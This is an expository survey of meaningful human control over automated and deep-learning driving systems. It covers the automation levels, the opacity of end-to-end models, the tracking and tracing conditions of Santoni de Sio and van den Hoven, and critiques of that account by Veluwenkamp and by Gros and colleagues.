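# Meaningful human control over automated driving and deep-learning systems

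## Automated driving, learned models and the idea of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, rather than software, stay in control of what an automated system does and remain answerable for it. Its opposite is nominal control, in which the person officially in charge lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but researchers have since developed the idea in detail for cars. Much of that work comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where engineers, philosophers and psychologists studied the question together from 2017 to 2021. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) state the project's assumption that persons and institutions should remain in ultimate control of driving in mixed traffic,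 and morally responsible for it, even when nobody has a hand on the wheel.

Meaningful human control was easier to picture when engineers wrote driving software line by line. Much of that software now consists of deep-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data. Nobody can read their inner workings the way a programmer reads code. Whether anyone controls a car that runs on such a model depends first on what the person inside still has to do.

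### The levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the industry's common scale. Its six levels differ in how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs. This task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. The table condenses the summary chart from SAE (2022).

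| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly; steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
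| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing; the system does not require a takeover |
| 5 | Drives, under all conditions | Nothing |

The important line is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the scale, explains that up to Level 2 the person is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands idle. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task and is called an "automated driving system". The "limited conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 make up the system's operational design domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists the usual limits as certain road types, speeds, weather conditions or a set geographic area.

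An automation level describes how the work of driving is divided between the person and the car, and is a poor guide to what the car can do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of products, known in the trade as "L2++", that can carry out an entire city trip, including junctions, while the driver watches and stands ready to intervene. A Level 4 robotaxi performs much the same manoeuvres with nobody watching from the driver's seat. Two cars can therefore pass the same obstacle in the same way, even though the driver of the first has a duty to prevent a mistake and the occupant of the second may be asleep.

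### One decision in two designs

Suppose a delivery van is stopped half on the kerb in a narrow two-way street. A car behind it must wait or cross the centre line to get past.

In a modular system, engineers split the driving task into stages and define what each stage passes to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser) collect raw data. A localisation stage places the car on a map, which gives the width of the lane and the position of the centre line. Perception then draws a box around, say, a van, labels it a vehicle and records that it is stationary. Prediction forecasts the next several seconds, for example that the van will stay where it is and a cyclist will arrive from the other direction. The planning stage compares waiting with pulling out and produces a trajectory, and the control stage converts the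 trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

People can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the car sits behind the van for two minutes, an engineer can find in the log, for example, that the perception stage classified the van correctly but the prediction stage gave it a high chance of moving off. The engineer can then adjust the prediction stage, or the rule about crossing the centre line, without changing the rest. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) counts this ease of tracing errors among the main advantages of the design.

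The same joints between modules also lose information. Kapse notes that a perception module typically passes on only a box and a class label and drops the surrounding scene. For the van, that could mean losing the hazard lights and the courier at the open rear door, the cues a human driver uses to recognise that the van is not about to move. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If perception mistakes the van for the last car in a queue, a planner that works perfectly will wait behind it indefinitely. Streets also produce more unusual situations than engineers can write rules for, which Nebot and Berrio Perez regard as a basic limit of the rule-based approach. A modular system is not fully transparent either, because the perception stage is usually itself a trained network. The engineer can see that it labelled the van as queueing traffic without being able to tell why.

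An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one network, trained as a whole. It takes the same camera images and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short path that either bends around the van or stops behind it. In between, the network turns the images into successive long lists of numbers. In the pure form of the design, no entry in those lists means "van" or "parked", and no line of code concerns the centre line. People can read the input and the output, and they can run experiments, such as erasing the van from the image and checking whether the path changes. To alter the behaviour, they have to change the training data or the training objective and train the network again. This changes parameters that also govern how the car behaves everywhere else.

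Few current systems are purely end-to-end. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term has become overloaded. Many systems described as end-to-end keep structured intermediate results, such as detected objects, maps or grids of occupied space. They count as end-to-end because training tunes all of these together to improve the final plan. In such a system, the engineer may again have a box around the van to inspect, but it explains less than it would in a modular pipeline, where the planner has little other information. When other learned features also reach the planner, a correct box does not establish that the car waited because of the van.

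### What training does, and why the result is opaque

Training usually starts with imitation. A fleet records what its sensors registered at each moment, o, and what the human driver did, a. The network is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters, θ. In the simplest version, training searches for the parameters that make this sum small:

E(θ) = Σ ( f(o; θ) − a )²

The sum covers all the recorded moments. At each step, an algorithm works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. In many of the recordings, drivers pulled around parked vans, and in many others they waited behind vans stuck in traffic. After enough steps, the network's output differs between the two cases roughly as the drivers' behaviour did, even though the formula has no terms for vans or for reasons to pass them.

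Once a car trained by imitation drifts a little from what a human would have done, it meets situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors compound, as Guan and colleagues explain. Developers therefore add a second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the model drives (mostly in simulation) and training raises the expected total of a numerical reward. Nebot and Berrio Perez list larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions as typical ingredients of the reward. Simulation can also supply rare dangers, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van. In this phase people do put their purposes in writing, but as a score for results across a huge number of situations, without specifying what should happen at this van.

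This makes the models opaque, meaning that people cannot tell from a model's internals why it produced a given output. The makers chose the architecture, the data and the reward, and they can print out every parameter, but they have no way to translate the parameters into reasons. Training checks only outputs, so any internal arrangement that yields the right paths will pass, including one that depends on a cue nobody had in mind. ALVINN, the 1989 research vehicle with which Kapse begins the history of the approach, had a single hidden layer of 29 units between its sensors and its steering output, but modern networks are too large to read through by hand.

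A case from the robotaxi developer Motional illustrates the practical effect of opacity. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, recounts that a test car with an experimental learned planner kept stopping near a traffic cone. The experienced safety operator in the car blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed the cone. They found the cause only after adding a module that makes the planner act through named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner was responding as if a stopped vehicle stood ahead, when there was none. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described the method in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and the finished paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Engineers can evidently reduce opacity, but here it took a purpose-built module trained on 130 million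 labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

### What the companies use in 2026

Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, used one network to replace the whole chain from camera input to vehicle controls, along with thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, defended the choice in a post on X, which Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported. In a passage that the blogger qwagrox reproduces, he argues that human values are extremely hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data, which bears directly on human control. On that view, a million examples of people driving convey what people want better than a hand-written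 rule about the centre line.

The British company Wayve takes a similar approach. Its software works without high-definition maps, according to Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive Alex Kendall accepted the description of the product as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic network in between. But he added that more data alone will not make hallucinations go away, so the architecture also has to be safe by design.

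Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis, rejects the pure form. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also dismisses the old approach, with a separate module for each kind of object, as "modular spaghetti". The company has moved to fewer and larger models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange learned numerical features and train together from end to end, but the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In the van's case, a path into the oncoming cyclist should fail this check regardless of the main model's internals. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" too, so it is unlikely to be a short list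 of rules that an inspector could quickly read.

NVIDIA, which supplies software to carmakers, runs an end-to-end model, Alpamayo, alongside a classical, safety-certified perception and planning stack. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA assigns the core driving to the end-to-end model and uses the classical stack for redundancy and guardrails. Mobileye, a competitor in driver assistance, argues against relying on end-to-end learning alone. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* concedes that end-to-end learning may let a car drive for a few hours between failures, but holds that driverless operation requires intervals orders of magnitude longer. It illustrates this with a single Tesla demonstration, which is weak evidence for a general limit.

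These are vendors' descriptions of their own products and their rivals', and some of the contrast is marketing. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the whole industry is moving towards end-to-end designs, and Waymo's joint training fits that. Two differences remain between the hybrid systems, which join learned networks to explicit models or rules, and Tesla's design as outsiders describe it: whether the car produces intermediate output that people can read, and whether anything outside the main network can veto its decision. A person could hope to set limits in advance at either of those points.

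### Who might be in control

Several people could claim some control over the car behind the van. At Level 2 the driver can brake or take the wheel. A passenger in a robotaxi chooses little beyond the destination. A remote assistant in an operations centre can tell the car that the van is parked and the way around it is clear, but the car still drives itself. Engineers choose the training data, the reward and any fixed limits. The company decides where the cars operate and when a new version is ready for release, and the regulator decides whether they may operate at all and on what terms. People further from the van have less influence over this manoeuvre but more over thousands of similar ones.

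The person closest to the controls therefore does not always have real control. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) point to accidents in which the driver could reach the controls and was expected to act, both by the manufacturer and under the law, but no one could reasonably have done so in the circumstances. They call this kind of responsibility nominal.

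### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from worry about control that is only nominal. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces it to the political debate on autonomous weapons, citing the campaign group Article 36 in 2013 and the analysts Horowitz and Scharre in 2015. Also in 2015, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A soldier who approves targets picked by a machine is formally in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the time to refuse. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases, but it was less clear what the term included, and Horowitz and Scharre were already criticising its continued use without an agreed meaning.

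Roff and Moyes (2016) asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and a human who can act in time and answer for the result. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018), an early application of the idea to driving, kept close to the military model. It requires the operator to make informed and conscious decisions, to know enough about the context and lawfulness of an action, and to be properly trained. Both lists fit poorly when a learned model drives the car, because the model is not transparent and at Level 4 there is no operator in the car to inform or train.

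The argument that made meaningful human control seem necessary for cars is older than the phrase. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that we can fairly blame a person for a harm only if that person had some ability to predict and control what caused it. A machine that learns from its surroundings comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control, so nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harms it causes. A crash in which an automated car pulls out to pass a van and hits a cyclist could be such a harm if the passenger was reading, the engineers wrote no instruction about passing vans, and the company tested the software in a vast number of scenes that did not include this one.

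Matthias's argument needs updating because it concerned machines that keep learning while in use. Waymo describes a cycle in which it collects driving data, retrains the model, tests it in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. People therefore choose when the model's behaviour changes, which gives them more control than Matthias allowed. But much of the problem remains because the model is opaque, and the people who approve a release cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in the next situation on the road. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that the literature has likewise shifted its focus from learning itself to opacity, complexity and unpredictability. They also report that some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or that AI has added anything new to them.

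In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished the loss of blame from three other losses: people's ability to explain to one another the behaviour of a system they are part of, officials' ability to explain it to the public, and the readiness of designers and users to see and meet their obligations before anything goes wrong. A law that only names someone to pay damages would restore none of these three. The Delft group's remedy does not depend on finding a single operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system can be under human control without anyone steering it, provided that its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (the tracking condition) and that its outcomes can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

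## The view that control means responding to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) derived the tracking and tracing conditions from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

Delft researchers have tried out their account on an everyday scene. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid lines forbid crossing into it, and the car stays behind the cyclist for a long time. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed this scene to 18 experts on automated vehicles and asked what would happen next and why. No crash is imminent, but the passenger, the cyclist and the authority responsible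 for the lines may each want something different from the car.

### A theory of responsibility, extended to machines

The account starts from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in the brain, in upbringing or in circumstances. They judge responsibility by the quality of the process that produced the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this view because it allows people to remain responsible when a machine makes some of the decisions. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a device would end that responsibility.

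In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set two conditions for the relevant kind of control, which they call "guidance control". One is that the process must be moderately responsive to reasons. According to Veluwenkamp's summary in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), this means the process must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some of them in at least some circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street does not meet this condition if they agree that they ought to help but cannot make themselves go out.

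The other condition is that the process must be the person's own. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot shift responsibility to the coin. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but fails this condition because the reasons are someone else's.

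Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, so the same conditions apply to the people and the device together. Their account depends on this step, because anyone who regards the car as a separate agent and the passenger as a bystander has little reason to apply a theory of human action to the car.

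### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however much software and hardware lies between the people who hold those reasons and the outcome. The system must also register the relevant facts, because a car that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign cannot respond to anyone's concern for cyclists.

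The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick argued that a true and justified belief is not yet knowledge, because the believer might have held it even if it had been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It classified the pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

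Tracking depends on what the car would do if the scene were different, so waiting behind the cyclist is not enough to show it. The car should probably pass if the line is broken and the view is clear, but it should wait if a lorry is approaching, whatever the line looks like. One car might wait because of the lines, and another because the road resembles stretches where drivers in the training data rarely overtook. Nobody could tell them apart in the actual scene, but they would behave differently across these other cases.

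Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into the tracing condition. Philosophers often explain tracing with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with many people and a machine. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

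Tracing requires the same person to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for what it does. Suppose the programmers of an automated car know that it handles cyclists badly but assume that the driver will step in, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car. Nobody then meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case, with programmers and commanders, and conclude that it contains a responsibility gap even though no one meant any harm.

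Both conditions are necessary, but a system can meet them to different degrees. Suryana (2026) put forward for defence, in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have proposed four properties to bring the two conditions closer to engineering practice.

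### Why a hand on the wheel may not be enough

Suppose the car behind the cyclist is only partially automated, and its driver has her hands on the wheel. She could pull out at any moment, so in the ordinary sense she is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present in this way is not enough. A person may lack the information or options to do more than react, like an operator who automatically presses a button whenever a lamp lights up, an example they take from Horowitz and Scharre. She may also be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, add that drivers may have to monitor an automated car more closely than human attention allows, which leaves them with control in name only.

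Suppose an engineer decided a year earlier how the car should treat solid lines. He knows how it behaves behind slow cyclists, including where it fails, and he accepts that people may blame him for it. The account counts him among the people in control, even though he will never see this road, because the car's waiting carries out his decision and he meets both parts of the tracing condition. The legislators who made the no-crossing rule can also share control, provided the car would behave differently if they changed it.

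Roorda argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it, even if no one approves the individual strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be present, but they object that following a procedure does not guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. The same objection applies to an engineer who signs a release form for a car without understanding it.

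The people who build roads can also contribute to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles as a way to keep under control a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. A cycle path would have a similar effect here because it would remove the conflict. On this account, it would increase human control even though no one would have more direct control of the car.

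### From distal to proximal reasons

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose reasons count. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. They drew on John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Suryana presents the resulting scheme with a fourth, moral level at the top. The table applies the scheme to the cyclist, from the most distal reasons to the most proximal.

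| Level | Reasons in the cyclist case | Who typically has them |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Protect vulnerable road users; respect traffic law | Policymakers, the public |
| Strategic | Reach the office on time | The passenger |
| Tactical | Pass the cyclist now, or wait for a better place | The passenger, other road users |
| Operational | Steer left, brake, keep a distance | The driver, if there is one; the designers |

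Michon's model concerns the tasks of a single driver, whereas the scale can include people far from the car. Reasons higher on the scale explain behaviour through the reasons below them. For example, the car steers left to pass, and it passes to reach the office. Veluwenkamp remarks that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never define the scale exactly, but that proximal reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action.

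The scale helps explain why obeying the driver's inputs is not enough for tracking. A car that turns whenever the driver turns the wheel responds perfectly to her most proximal reasons. But if it lets her drift into a cyclist while she looks at her phone, it fails to respond to her more distal wish to arrive without hurting anyone. More automation can therefore increase human control if it makes the car respond to reasons that nobody can express through the pedals.

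### Whose reasons win

Suryana describes a model, sketched by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which the car responds to the most proximal reasons unless more distal ones override them. Behind the cyclist, the traffic rule would override the passenger's wish to pass, and the car would wait. But the rule exists for safety, and if the opposite lane is empty, it is unclear whether waiting makes anyone safer. The scale from proximal to distal reasons does not settle whether the car should follow the rule or its purpose.

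Researchers who share this framework differ on whether an automated car should ever break traffic rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that it should always comply with all the traffic rules set by public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions too. Mecacci and colleagues accept that swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision may be right, but they object to designers letting cars break rules merely because human drivers do. They argue that traffic law has at least indirect democratic approval, so a designer who builds in exceptions takes over a decision that belongs to the legislature. A court can also ask a human driver to justify crossing the line, and Mecacci and colleagues doubt that anything comparable would work for a machine.

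The experts in the interviews were more willing to let the car pass the cyclist. Suryana reports that only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind. Several others said it should pass, because following closely for a long time puts stress on the cyclist, frustrates the people behind and disrupts traffic. When asked to rank the intentions of the people involved, 12 experts put the cyclist's first and five put the policymakers' first. Nobody put the passenger's first, and one expert refused to rank them, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide.

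Suryana derives a principle for such cases from these answers. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but it may depart from it within narrow limits when strict obedience would harm vulnerable users or the wider public, provided that safety is fully preserved. The departure must serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car.

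This is a sensible compromise, but the evidence for it is thin. The sample was small, mostly Western and partly recruited through the researchers' own networks. The experts also spoke on behalf of cyclists and legislators, who did not get to state their own reasons. Putting the cyclist first also does not settle which manoeuvre the car should choose. In the question, the cyclist wanted a safe distance, which the car could provide either by dropping back or by passing with plenty of room. Interviewees gave safety as a reason for both manoeuvres. Suryana therefore doubts that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would work and prefers a ranking that depends on context.

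Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried to make such conflicts computable. They gave the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour satisfies each of them. In simplified notation, two of the scores are:

R(policymaker) = e^(−0.2x), where x is how far the car is over the centre line

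R(driver) = e^(−0.2(t − T)), where t is the time spent close behind the cyclist and T is the time the driver will tolerate

Each score is 1 until the car crosses the line or the driver's patience runs out. The cyclist's score is a term for distance multiplied by a term for how long the car has followed too closely. If any score falls below a set minimum, the car must look for a new path. The method prompted this replanning in simulation, though the planner was conventional rather than learned.

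Choosing the constants in these scores involves moral judgement. If x is in metres and t in seconds, the policymaker's score is still 0.67 when a car is two metres over the line, while ten seconds of excess waiting cut the driver's score to 0.14. Suryana and colleagues present the constants as adjustable, so whoever adjusts them decides whose reasons get more weight. The model also bases the policymaker's score only on the car's position relative to the line, leaving out the line's purpose.

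Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not regard this as a flaw in their theory. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant takes a moral judgement, and that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given car meets it. It is reasonable to leave that judgement outside the theory, but a company could then declare almost any car to be under control by choosing the relevant reasons after seeing how it drives. The condition constrains anyone only if somebody with the authority to do so names the relevant people and reasons beforehand.

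### Control or only good behaviour

A critic could grant that the car drives considerately and still deny that anyone controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves compare tracking to the way a fund follows the stock market, yet nobody would say that the stock market is in charge of the fund. Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede part of the point. They call their theory a "control philosophy", not an operational theory of control, and they base control on an abstract coordination between people's reasons and the system's behaviour rather than mainly on causal steering. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "control".

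Still, the theory distinguishes control from good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, so it is under her control, which makes her culpable. A system that achieves worthy results without responding to reasons is not under control, however efficient it is.

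The cyclist case allows a similar test. According to one of the experts, British law permits drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling at less than 10 mph. A car that tracks the reasons of legislators would wait where the law forbids passing and have passing as an option where the law allows it. If a car would wait everywhere, whatever the law was, it is not under the legislators' control, even though it behaves well.

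Santoni de Sio and colleagues count drivers, policymakers and traffic regulations as parts of the "system", so a car could track a new law through engineers who retrain it. That is reasonable, but it makes the condition easy to meet, since nearly every manufacturer eventually responds to new laws. Someone would have to specify how quickly and precisely the car's behaviour must follow the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people need to set a threshold for how reliably a system responds, but they do not propose one.

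### Veluwenkamp's critique

Herman Veluwenkamp is sympathetic to the approach but argues that its defenders have been unclear about what a reason is. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts, and on the usual account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A person can have one without the other. If the passenger wants to pass the cyclist because she thinks her meeting starts at nine when it actually starts at ten, she has a motivating reason to hurry but no normative one. The mistake would be more serious if she believed the opposite lane was empty while a motorcycle was approaching.

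Veluwenkamp finds that much of the literature, including the work on the scale of reasons, discusses intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's theory depends on normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes that it will give her a high. She lacks control because she cannot act on her normative reasons to stop. A theory that relies on Fischer and Ravizza for its justification must therefore require systems to track normative reasons.

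This leads to a second problem, because defenders of the theory expect tracking to help identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp quotes a 2018 paper by Calvert and others, according to which drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same situation. The cyclist's safety would then be as much a reason for the engineer as for the passenger or the legislator, so we could not tell which of them was in control from the fact that the car keeps a safe distance. Veluwenkamp's own example is a military system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim is decent, but if the system kills someone unjustly, we cannot tell from the aim who should answer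 for it.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then disagree with a large part of moral philosophy. They can go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from. Or they can give up the idea that tracking assigns responsibility and rely on tracing alone to do so. He prefers the last.

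The Delft researchers have taken up part of the criticism. In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues define reasons as normative reasons and cite Veluwenkamp for the distinction. In practice, the older reading persists. The ranking question used people's intentions as stand-ins for their reasons, and the simulation represents the driver's reason as impatience, which is a motivation.

The repair also weakens the reply to the previous objection. The commander's weapon responds to what she wants, not to what she has good reason to do. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, and the reply loses its clearest case of control without good behaviour. Tracking then comes close to requiring the machine to do whatever there is most reason to do, and only tracing would distinguish human control from good conduct.

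### What follows for learned models

The tracking condition does not require a mechanism that people can read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their ideas apply equally to machine learning, and that a system may work by probabilities as long as it responds to the world well enough. An end-to-end model with no code about solid lines could meet the condition if it waited and passed in the right circumstances, while a modular car with a legible rule could fail it if the rule allowed no justified exceptions.

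Opacity matters because engineers must be able to show that the system responds to human reasons. If they cannot read the model, they have to vary the scene and watch what the model does, and they will vary only the features they suspect matter. They may change the lines, the oncoming traffic and the cyclist's speed and still miss a feature the model relies on, like the snow behind the wolves. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses this kind of test on the same scene to examine whether vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, respond to human reasons.

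Training on human driving creates a further difficulty. Mecacci and colleagues point out that if cars learn that drivers usually ignore a speed limit, the cars will ignore it too. A model can also pick up the habit of crossing solid lines from recordings of human drivers, but the recordings do not show whether those drivers had good reasons or were impatient.

Tracing is the harder condition for these models to meet, because somebody has to understand what the car can do. That person need not understand every parameter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems built by others. The pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that check feasible. An engineer might similarly understand a learned model through its test record, knowing, for example, that it waits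 behind cyclists on well-marked roads but is unreliable where the paint has worn off.

The definition sets no threshold for this knowledge. If the undiscovered failures are rare and resemble the known ones, the engineer's understanding may be enough. But if the model can fail in ways that no one could have anticipated from the tests, no one can understand the possible effects of using it. The car is then outside meaningful human control by the theory's standard, even if it has so far responded to every cyclist exactly as people would want.

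## The view that deep learning takes control away

The Delft account allows a learned model to be under human control, provided that somebody understands well enough what the model can do. But in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) argue that deep learning itself is an obstacle to control. They want carmakers to combine it with explicit models and a written ethical goal function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the car can choose the least harmful one. Their argument covers Levels 3 to 5, where the car drives without anyone having to watch the road.

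They conclude in one passage that relying on deep learning alone "may impose limitations" on control, and in another that such systems lack it. The stronger version deserves a closer look because it would rule out this approach to building cars.

### The argument in five steps

Gros and colleagues spread the argument over separate discussions of adaptability, transparency and control. In order, its steps are:

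1. People have meaningful control over a system only if they understand it and can influence all its relevant aspects.
2. A deep network holds its model of the world and its priorities implicitly, in its parameters.
3. When such a network errs, people therefore cannot find the cause, remove the bad example behind it or insert the value that was missing.
4. People therefore cannot correct the network's decisions.
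5. A car that runs on such a network alone is therefore not under meaningful human control.

The word "relevant" limits the first premise to the parts that matter morally, such as how much room the car gives a cyclist. Nobody has to influence every parameter. Gros and colleagues also don't insist on a driver at the wheel. They write of the "human before the loop", meaning people who exercise control through design, development and governance. On this reading, the premise is plausible. If a society wants cars to put pedestrians' safety ahead of punctuality, somebody must be able to set that priority in the car and check that it is there.

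They cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven for the demand to influence all relevant aspects, but that demand does not appear in the cited work. In the nearest passage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that mere presence is not enough for control, since a person may influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more morally. This does not make influence over everything a condition of control, and the tracing condition requires only understanding. A reader can therefore accept the Delft theory and reject the first premise.

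The second premise concerns the "world model", the representation a system uses to predict what will happen around it. Gros and colleagues call a world model explicit when it defines objects and the relations between them. An end-to-end network learns something that serves the same purpose, but it contains no explicit definition of a cyclist, for example, that an engineer could look up.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that people write down goals for deep learning too, in the training formula. Developers can also choose to train on recordings of school zones and then test whether the car stops at crossings. But the resulting parameters may still favour convenience over safety without anyone having decided or noticed that they do. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, add that even a value designers built in may not last,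 because machine learning can lead a system to adapt in ways that "disembody" that value.

The third step contains three complaints. One is that opacity hides the causes of errors, and people who work on these models agree. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write that engineers debug end-to-end models by repeatedly selecting data and retraining, guided mainly by "best guesses".

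Another complaint is that the influence of bad examples is hard to remove. Suppose the training set includes many recordings of a driver who habitually squeezed past cyclists. Deleting the files does not undo what the network has learned from them. Engineers would have to find those recordings among millions and retrain the network, which could also change how it behaves in other situations. This is a serious difficulty, but Gros and colleagues overstate it when they write, under transparency, of "the inability to remove bad examples". Under adaptability, they write only that removing incorrect data "can be difficult".

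The last complaint is that deep learning makes a system's values harder to adjust. A regulator who wants more room for cyclists can ask the makers of a rule-based planner to change one number. An end-to-end network contains no such number, so its engineers have to retrain it and then test whether the retraining had the intended effect.

If all three complaints hold, people can stop a car or take it off the road, but they cannot correct how it makes decisions. This matters most after a crash. As Gros and colleagues point out, a company that cannot explain an incident will struggle to account for it in court and to learn from it. The company may retrain the network until the car passes the same street safely, yet leave the cause of the crash in place.

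### Advice and action

Gros and colleagues accept opacity in systems such as a lane-keeping assistant, as long as the system performs reliably and the driver remains in control. They object to opacity in a car that makes its own driving decisions, because the car acts on those decisions at once, without anyone reviewing them first.

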